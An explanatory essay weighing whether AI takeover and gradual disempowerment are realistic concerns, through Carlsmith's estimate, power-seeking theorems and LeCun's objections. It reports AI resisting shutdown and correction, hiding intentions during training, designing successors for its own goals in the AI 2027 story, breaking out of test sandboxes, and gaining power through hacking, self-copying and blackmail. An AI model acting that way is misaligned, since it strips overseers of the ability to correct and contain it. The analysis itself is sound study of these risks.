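# Is AI Control over Economic and Political Decisions a Realistic Concern or an Overstated One?

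## What does losing control of decisions to AI mean?

In writing on artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them. Some AI researchers warn that people could lose control of economic and political decisions in this way, either because AI systems seize it or because people gradually hand it over. Others, including prominent computer scientists, call these scenarios exaggerated.

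Official definitions differ on whether control must be hard to regain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An AI system that ignores its operators for an afternoon could meet the European definition but would fall well short of the report's.

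People worried about machines taking control before AI existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", an idea he credited to Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes how this could happen. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, observed that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped the line six months earlier. The machine needs no malice, or even much intelligence, to cause this harm. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in,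 Wiener wrote, its users had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. The debate returned in 2026, after AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests and people inside the industry issued new warnings. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press that experts still had no consensus on how likely a catastrophe was.

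### Advising, deciding, and deciding for good

Imagine a ministry where caseworkers read each application for childcare benefit and grant or refuse it. The ministry then buys a model that gives every application a fraud score. The model only advises the caseworkers, who still make the decisions.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, blurs the line between AI advising on a decision and AI making it. A caseworker who has a hundred files to close by Friday, and who must justify every departure from the system's score but not following it, will mostly follow it, even though they formally make the decision.

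Suppose the ministry next lets the system refuse any application above a certain score. The system now makes that decision, but a family can appeal, an official can overturn the refusal, and the ministry can take back the power it delegated.

A decision becomes irrevocable when nobody can undo its effects in time. A family, for example, may lose its home before its appeal succeeds. The ministry's use of the model can also become irrevocable, though less noticeably, if the ministry dismisses its caseworkers, loses their knowledge of how to apply the rules, and rebuilds its payment system around the model. The minister could still legally switch the model off, but doing so would stop everyone's benefits. Arguments about a slow loss of human influence mostly concern this kind of dependence.

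The risk is greater with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human input. The scoring model only produces a number, but an agent told to clear the backlog might read the applications, look up incomes in the tax register, write to the families and halt suspicious payments, handling thousands of cases overnight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people then have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm. The danger depends heavily on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can access and what it is allowed to do. An agent that can read the tax register but cannot stop payments can make mistakes all night and do little harm.

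Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch authorities used AI to flag benefit applicants as high-risk, apparently based on features related to nationality and income. Thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Flagging caused this harm even though it is the most modest of the roles described above. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) uses the case as an example of a system whose working goal had diverged from the goal of the people who deployed it.

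### What control consists of

Chin and colleagues complain that most writing on loss of control never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that would be met anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals met by luck, such as winning the lottery.

On their account control has four parts, all of which the benefits ministry needs:

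- It must be able to set its goals and change them, for instance when parliament rewrites the rules on who qualifies.
- It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over.
- It needs "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for enough capacity to cope with whatever its surroundings throw at it.
- The goals of its parts must serve the goal of the whole. A fraud unit that managers judge by the number of frauds it finds may not serve a ministry whose purpose is to pay families what they are owed.

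AI can damage any of these without gaining any control itself. If applicants used AI to send in ten times as many claims, with forged payslips attached, the ministry could lose control over who gets paid. Chin and colleagues define loss of control by whether people can still get what they care about, whereas the usual definitions are based on whether people still control the AI.

What losing control means depends on who the people are and which goals are at stake. A single person can gradually lose control by losing skills. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. These people then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This is a short-term result on one kind of task. Losing a skill matters little if nobody needs it any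 longer, but it matters more for a caseworker whose job is to catch an AI model's mistakes.

An organisation can lose control by replacing people with AI when those people did more than their managers had noticed. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Quality then fell in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to hire people again. Klarna could recover because it noticed the decline and could still recruit. Chin and colleagues would let AI help set everyday operational goals, which managers can check quickly. They would limit it to advice on strategy, where mistakes take longer to show.

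Humanity has no central authority and no agreed objectives. Its goals emerge from markets, culture and many institutions, and it can lose control gradually as people and organizations separately hand decisions to AI, often for sensible reasons. It has also relied on different institutions making different mistakes. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in late 2025. If banks, employers and ministries all rely on the same few models, someone wrongly rejected by one of them may be wrongly rejected by the others too.

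This account is so broad that a traveller who misses a train has lost control, as its proponents accept. By that standard, AI has already caused loss of control many times. The account does not by itself distinguish emergencies from ordinary setbacks, so the seriousness of a case depends largely on whether people can notice the failure, change course and rebuild. The Dutch families lost control of much of their lives, but the country kept enough control to expose the scandal and bring down the government responsible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases along similar lines, by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control.

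Some critics object that people never controlled such complex systems, and so have no control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply that people did have control, though it was never total, just as a shepherd with a good dog controls a flock without commanding each sheep.

### Takeover, gradual disempowerment and power concentration

In a takeover, AI systems seize power against people's wishes. Agents in the ministry, and in far more important places, would hide what they were doing and defeat attempts to shut them down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) classes this as "active" loss of control and distinguishes it from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate decisions that then grow too complex or opaque to oversee.

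Takeover scenarios usually begin with a misaligned AI system, one that pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Misalignment can happen by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment alone is not loss of control, because good enough safeguards might contain a misaligned system, as Uuk and colleagues note.

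The system would also have to be very capable, so many takeover scenarios involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Some critics reject the concept. In these scenarios, AI often reaches superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. The process would start with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

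Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in running them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could follow from present trends and incentives, without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile AI. Suppose a ministry that pays a benefit to families automates one task after another, each time because it saves money, and every system does what its operators ask. Decades later, there is still a minister and an appeals board, but neither can tell whether the rules serve the families, and nobody remembers how to run the benefit without these systems. Aligning each system with its own operator would not obviously prevent this, because no operator is looking after their combined effect.

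Power concentration is a different problem, in which a few people gain outsized power through AI that they control. For example, a minister might order an AI system to cut off benefits to the families of political opponents. When caseworkers did this work, hundreds of them would have had to go along with the order, and some would have refused or told a newspaper. A perfectly obedient AI system removes that obstacle. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the government has strengthened its control at the expense of the people's.

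People often treat these outcomes as one, partly because an ordinary citizen might notice little difference between them. But the remedies can conflict. Tools that make AI systems obey their owners more reliably help prevent takeover, but they make power concentration worse if the owners misuse them. Published definitions do not help much, because they divide the outcomes differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" to cover AI systems that undermine control, people who passively cede it and gradual change across society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) analyses sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

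### What "exaggerated" can mean

A sceptic who calls the concern exaggerated may mean that the outcome is impossible, that it is unlikely, or that it does not deserve priority now.

Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously, according to a summary of the 2026 safety report by ASIS, an association of security professionals. The report itself, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities, but this does not settle what later systems could do.

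The likelihood of losing control to AI is harder to estimate than the language of the debate suggests. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation in systems available up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They were grading the evidence, which points towards the risk but comes largely from artificial settings, and they explicitly did not offer a probability. A sceptic can accept every one of those studies and still expect AI to spread slowly enough through firms, public bodies and daily life to leave people plenty of time to respond.

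Setting priorities means deciding how to use limited money and attention. Chin cites one work in favor of making catastrophe from superintelligence a significant research priority and another in favor of putting resources into the risks of more limited software first. Neither position follows from a probability alone. A person who thinks takeover very unlikely may still rank it near the top because nobody could reverse it. Someone else may expect gradual disempowerment but be content to wait, believing that a slow process leaves time for correction. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

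The 2023 statement claims only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gives no probability, so showing that extinction is improbable is not enough to refute it, and signing it does not commit anyone to a forecast.

Sceptics also differ over which outcome they doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, arguing that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Another sceptic might find an AI takeover far-fetched but still worry a great deal about a minister who has an obedient AI system.

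## Would an AI system try to take control, and could it?

The argument that an AI system might try to take control begins with planning. Suppose an agent's only goal is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way to the café, so a capable planner has a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", appears in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).

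The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the point to almost any goal. A system usually does better at its task if it keeps running, gains resources and information, and improves its own thinking. It also does better, judged by its current goal, if nobody changes that goal. An AI system that aims to make as many paperclips as possible will make fewer if its owners rewrite it to aim for fewer, so it has a reason to resist the rewrite. Philosophers call these intermediate aims convergent instrumental goals because agents with very different final goals would find them useful. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) groups most of them under the heading of power.

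When people discover that an AI system's goal is wrong, they want to change it, but the system then has a reason to stop them.

### Where a bad goal could come from

An agent that shared its users' values would still have reasons to gain resources, but also reasons not to hurt anyone while doing so. The argument therefore also has to show that training could instil goals nobody intended. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that developers using current methods search for a system that performs well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives it ends up with.

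Rewards sometimes measure the wrong thing. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises the takeover argument but collects several examples of this. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for leaving as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In other cases the reward is fine but the agent learns the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it hoarded them and ignored the chests.

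Those agents were simple and their mistakes were obvious, but a more capable agent might be harder to catch. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), one precondition for a takeover is that some AI systems know whether they are in training or in use, since such a system could behave well only during training. Penalising every attempt to gain power that testers notice may not solve this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that because gaining power often helps with the task, training with this penalty could end up rewarding systems that gain power discreetly.

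### Self-improvement and the story of *AI 2027*

A misaligned system no cleverer than its operators would probably lose a fight with them. Many worried researchers expect recursive self-improvement to change that. The forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that this process would begin within two to ten years. It argued that AI companies can adopt AI faster than anyone else because they face little regulation, know the tools well, and already use their own newest models. Outside limits, such as the need for real-world experiments, could still slow the process.

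The group expects very rapid progress without a sudden jump. It compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous.

*AI 2027* (2025), written by the same group, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, presents the argument as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of agents mainly to speed up its own research, and each generation helps build the next. By late 2027, a model called Agent-4 does AI research better than any person. Its training has rewarded success more reliably than honesty, and it begins designing its successor to serve its own goals instead of the company's. Staff find evidence of this, but a Chinese competitor is only months behind, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to slow down.

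The story has two endings. In the first, the committee continues. The successor, Agent-5, wins the trust of politicians and generals, who give it more and more authority because its advice is so good. It strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and once robots can run the economy, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the second ending, the company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and manages to align them. Humanity survives, though the few people on the committee hold enormous power.

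Some of the story's background events happened sooner in reality. In the story, the US military signs large contracts with AI companies in late 2026, but the Defense Department signed $800 million of them in 2025. This is weak evidence for the rest of the story, because a long story can be wrong about its ending even if its setting is accurate. Carlsmith had a similar concern about his own argument, which he called "a very specific way things could go".

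### How a takeover could succeed or fail

Carlsmith lists ways a misaligned system might gain power. It could break into other computers, run more copies of itself on rented or stolen hardware, steal or earn money, and pay, persuade or blackmail people into helping. It could influence politics, or seize factories and weapons that already run without human workers. Much of this could begin through a computer, and some of it would be legal.

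An attempt to take control could also fail at many points. Factories and laboratories are hard to hide, and people would have their own AI systems to help defend them. Carlsmith thinks AI failures could become more severe, with systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, but people could still contain each one and then tighten the rules. People have shown such restraint before. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have refrained from cloning people.

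He gives several reasons why correction might not be enough. If AI improves very quickly, people get little practice with small failures before they face large ones. If safer systems cost more or work less well, cautious developers fall behind reckless ones. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after release, because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk of getting caught.

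In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on separate evidence for each of these transitions. Showing that an AI system can do serious damage does not show that the damage would spread, that every attempt to stop it would fail, or that people could never recover. People live in many places and circumstances, so even a worldwide disaster would not necessarily be permanent.

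### Working through Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. He gave each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, which allowed him to multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

The table shows his figures beside two variations, which change only the fourth and fifth premises.

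| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith (2021) | Sceptic | Worried researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% | 40% |
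| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | **25%** | **90%** |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | **5%** | **90%** |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what humanity could become | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 0.25% | about 16% |

Carlsmith's reasons matter more than his exact probabilities. He doubted the second premise mostly because collections of specialised tools might do the work, leaving little need for systems that plan. He gave the third a probability below one half, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. The fourth is higher because it assumes the third is true. If dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive, somebody will probably use them. On the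 fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from humanity losing power.

The sceptic's two figures come from superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, whom the company Good Judgment asked to assess the same premises. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports that they were more pessimistic than he was about the first three, giving probabilities of 80%, 90% and 58%. They thought dangerous systems were more likely than he did, but they were much more confident that people could contain them.

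The two imagined readers agree on four of the six premises, yet their final estimates differ by a factor of about 65. The worried researcher's figures are only an illustration, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

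Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can underestimate the overall risk. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, or may avoid giving very high probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the total too much. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, the superforecasters' six median figures multiply to about 0.2%, but they said 1% when Good Judgment asked for the overall probability.

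Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. Using low and high guesses for each premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his central estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the six premises. These totals help show where people disagree, which here is mainly over whether humans would catch and contain a system that sought power, but they are not forecasts for someone reading in late 2026.

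### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Thorstad, a philosopher, disputes an earlier step in the argument. He argues that even if power may help an agent with nearly any goal, it does not follow that the agent will seek power, let alone enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

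Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known theorem comes from *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). It describes a simplified world with a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. The agent moves between states so as to collect as much reward as it can. The power of a state s is then how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

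Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible rewards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

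Suppose an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that leads to more places, or shut down for good. If each state has a reward and those rewards are rearranged in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the right-hand room as the left, and at least as many favour either room as favour shutdown. In this sense, "most" goals favour keeping options open and staying switched on.

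Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes what it shows. The proof is about avoiding shutdown, which would help an agent that already wanted to disempower people, but it gives no reason to think an agent would want to. The paper containing the proof only conjectures that agents would also gather resources at others' expense. It defines power as just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, which an agent devoted to saving whales would also seek.

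He also changes the example by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland has more states than either room, so by the theorem's method of counting, most agents would choose it. If they would, developers have an easy way to neutralise dangerous AI. If a clever agent would instead see that the dream states are all much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

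Thorstad's last objection concerns the swaps. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less will shut down. Swapping that 3 with the value of a state in the right-hand room would make the agent go right, but that doesn't show how the actual agent will behave. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but it is not mere luck that he would rather help. Similarly, training does not choose an AI system's values at random.

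Tarsney replies with a more general result, which does not depend on rewards that add up over time. He defines a position as more powerful, roughly, if it gives an agent a wider range of possible results. On several versions of that definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But he also proves that many positions cannot be ranked this way, because the agent's preference between them depends on how easily it is satisfied. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly needs the power to prevent a few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please needs the power to bring about a few good ones.

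Near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can bring about almost anything can achieve almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that the theorems would predict more about a system with a good chance of total control than about one among many rivals, where a bid for power would take much effort and probably fail. Whether an AI would try to take control therefore depends partly on whether it could. He leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

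*The Veto Variable* (2026), a defence of the worried view, derives the incentive to remove human control without assuming random goals. It concedes to another critic, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that the result is an incentive and not a prediction. That seems right, because the theorems are not enough on their own and the argument depends mostly on what training does to a system's goals.

Thorstad is sceptical there too. Russell once imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, by then an old model, it refused on sensible moral grounds. Language models understand what people mean much better than a key-collecting agent does, so he expects fewer gross misunderstandings as they improve.

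But a system can understand a rule without following it. Thorstad himself observes that a system hoping to disempower people would be unlikely to announce its plans, so a reassuring answer from it is weak evidence. In a 2023 experiment, language models that researchers had tuned to maximise their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions of the models compared. Thorstad's stronger point is that, although there are many examples of systems learning the wrong goals, none he reviews comes close to a system that would accept the end of human power to achieve its goals.

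### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now leads AMI Labs, thinks the scenario is fanciful. He told Forlini that AI wiping out humanity did not worry him "at all" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Less than two weeks later, in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, a Korean news report).

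Yann LeCun's oldest objection is that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire to dominate. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave this drive to social animals, including humans, and that machines will lack it unless someone builds it in. The essay set off an online argument, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell answered that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without hatred or a survival instinct, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. LeCun replied that the robot's reason to keep running ends when the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

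LeCun is right that a system can be intelligent without craving power, but the worried researchers' argument does not depend on such a craving. His answer about safeguards depends on designers writing the system's goal directly. With current training methods, they mostly shape it indirectly and then test the result. Many useful jobs, such as keeping a company's website running, also have no natural end.

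LeCun also says that current systems are not clever enough, because they do not understand the physical world. In April he told an audience that these systems' skill with language fools people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In Seoul he argued that robots will need a new kind of AI that can predict what happens next and cope with situations outside its training.

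The AI Futures Project treats this as a temporary weakness. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. Driving therefore does not require huge amounts of experience, and the group sees no reason why AI could not learn to need less of it. Moreover, Carlsmith's first premise requires only a machine that beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or persuasion.

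LeCun's third objection is that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful AI will appear overnight. AI Futures Project accepts that progress is continuous and disputes only how steep it is. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a sudden leap either. Gradual progress would, however, give people more warnings and more time to respond, which would make his fourth and fifth premises less likely.

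The statistician and computer scientist Michael I. Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026). Others object that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. The AI Futures Project replies that Mozart was clearly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein. Such comparisons work when the gap is large, as the scenario supposes it would be.

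Finally, LeCun regards safety as ordinary engineering. He said in Seoul that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. LeCun blamed the test environment, telling Forlini that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky.

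This is his most practical objection, and good enough containment could defeat the takeover argument at its fourth step. Carlsmith replies that the engineering problem is unusual. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but a misaligned planner might actively work against the people trying to contain it. LeCun's diagnosis also fits the case for worry better than he allows. An agent that breaks out of its test environment because doing so helps with its task is behaving as the argument about instrumental goals describes, even though it has no wish to rebel.

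### What the results of late 2026 change

Some of LeCun's claims about AI's abilities have held up better than others. In May 2026 he said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", according to Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude overtook him near the end. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

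This refutes the May statement. LeCun's position in October was narrower. He said in Seoul that AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software, and a proof falls within that exception. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim closer to the boundary of the exception. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model could not have copied those answers, though LeCun might fairly say that such calculations are mostly mathematics.

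ARC-AGI-3 is a broader test, because a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The puzzles are much simpler than a kitchen or a street, but they test part of what LeCun says these systems lack, which is the ability to learn how an unfamiliar environment responds to their actions. The speed of the change also makes his claim that progress is gradual less reassuring, because eight months is little time to write a safety standard.

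The evidence better supports his point about the physical world. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A system that misreads pictures would struggle to run a factory unaided, but it might still be very good at breaking into the factory's computers, so this weakness makes only some routes to power harder.

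The remaining objections do not depend on what AI can do. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence that Claude wants anything, and it does not narrow the gap Thorstad identifies between having a use for power and pursuing it whatever the consequences. LeCun's case for ordinary engineering depends on how well companies contain their systems. Greater ability makes good containment more important but does not show that containment is impossible.

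Carlsmith's arithmetic roughly limits how much the new results alone can change his estimate. A reader who treats his first two premises as certain and leaves the other four unchanged gets about 10% instead of 5%. That reader would reach a much higher or lower estimate only by changing their mind about the goals AI systems learn or about whether people would stop them in time.

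## How could people lose influence without an AI takeover?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by six researchers, argues that people could lose most of their influence over the economy and the state even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

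"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well largely because they could not run without human participation. Companies need workers, treasuries need taxpayers and armies need soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, companies and governments lose one of their main reasons to look after people, even if nobody intends this.

The argument has six claims, which differ in how well the evidence supports them.

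| Claim | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this | Historical evidence, with many exceptions |
| 2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and by supplying the labour and thinking that the systems need | Historical evidence, though nobody has seen a society that did not need people |
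| 3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken | Analogy, mainly with oil-funded states |
| 4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Evidence that such rewards exist, and assumed AI ability |
| 5. Damage to one system spreads to the others | Evidence that money influences politics, and a guess about how far this goes |
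| 6. If the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to stay alive | Assumed AI ability, and the assumption that nobody reverses the drift |

The last four claims all depend on AI becoming able to do nearly all the work people do. The proofs of late 2026 make this easier to believe of desk work than of nursing or plumbing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who broadly accepts all six claims, adds a seventh in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects owners to let AI systems act without direct human control, because owners who insist on approving each step will lose out to those who don't.

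### Influence from choosing and influence from being needed

People influence the economy and the state deliberately when they buy things or vote. They also have influence they may never think about, because others need them. A government that lets its schools and hospitals decay will have fewer skilled workers and lower tax receipts, so it has a reason to maintain them even in years without an election. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this implicit influence because no society has ever been without it. For the same reason, nobody has direct evidence of what would happen if it disappeared.

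People's influence through spending and voting depends partly on their work being needed. Most people buy things with their wages, and Mowshowitz thinks that votes carry weight partly because people who feel ignored can strike or rebel. A state that needs neither human workers nor human soldiers has less to fear from strikes and rebellions.

But being needed doesn't by itself give people influence. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved, and dictators depend on the workers and soldiers they oppress. People gain influence from being needed only if they can refuse to cooperate, which usually takes laws, unions or somewhere else to go. Institutions have therefore probably given people some of the influence that the argument attributes to their being needed, and might continue to do so.

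### Why companies would hand over decisions

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of national income goes to people for their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses these figures to explain why so much production serves people. Companies make what households will buy, and households buy it largely with wages. If AI replaced most workers, households would have less to spend relative to other buyers. More of the economy might then consist of AI-run companies selling one another chips, electricity and data.

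Competition could push companies to hand decisions to AI systems even if their managers would prefer to stay in charge. For example, one insurer's managers might approve every price and every large claim, while a competitor uses an AI system that settles claims in seconds and its managers read a monthly summary. If the AI system's decisions are about as good, the competitor can charge less, and the first insurer must copy it or lose its customers.

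In a profile also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out that the first companies and politicians to delegate decisions to AI would see it as a success. The problems might appear only later, when a board overrules its AI system and the share price falls, or an official finds that she no longer understands a public service well enough to change it.

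*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people would compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they competed with AI agents working alone. If these teams worked faster but their work reflected human values less well, people could begin to lose influence while they still had jobs. This is a conjecture about where present habits could lead, and the study did not measure it.

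Earlier machines also replaced workers, but most of those workers found other work that machines could not do. The argument depends on the assumption that AI, unlike earlier machines, could soon learn the new jobs too.

Expectations about AI could begin to displace workers before AI can do their jobs well. A law firm that expects AI to do its junior lawyers' work within five years has little reason to train junior lawyers now, and students have little reason to study law. Fewer people then become good at the work, so AI looks better by comparison. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this falling investment in human skills as one of the pressures that would speed up the replacement of workers. Researchers disagree about whether AI has already reduced hiring of young workers.

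### What could happen to wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation would affect pay. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. The paper divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding numbers takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot. As computing power grows, machines can do more of the tasks, leaving fewer that only people can do.

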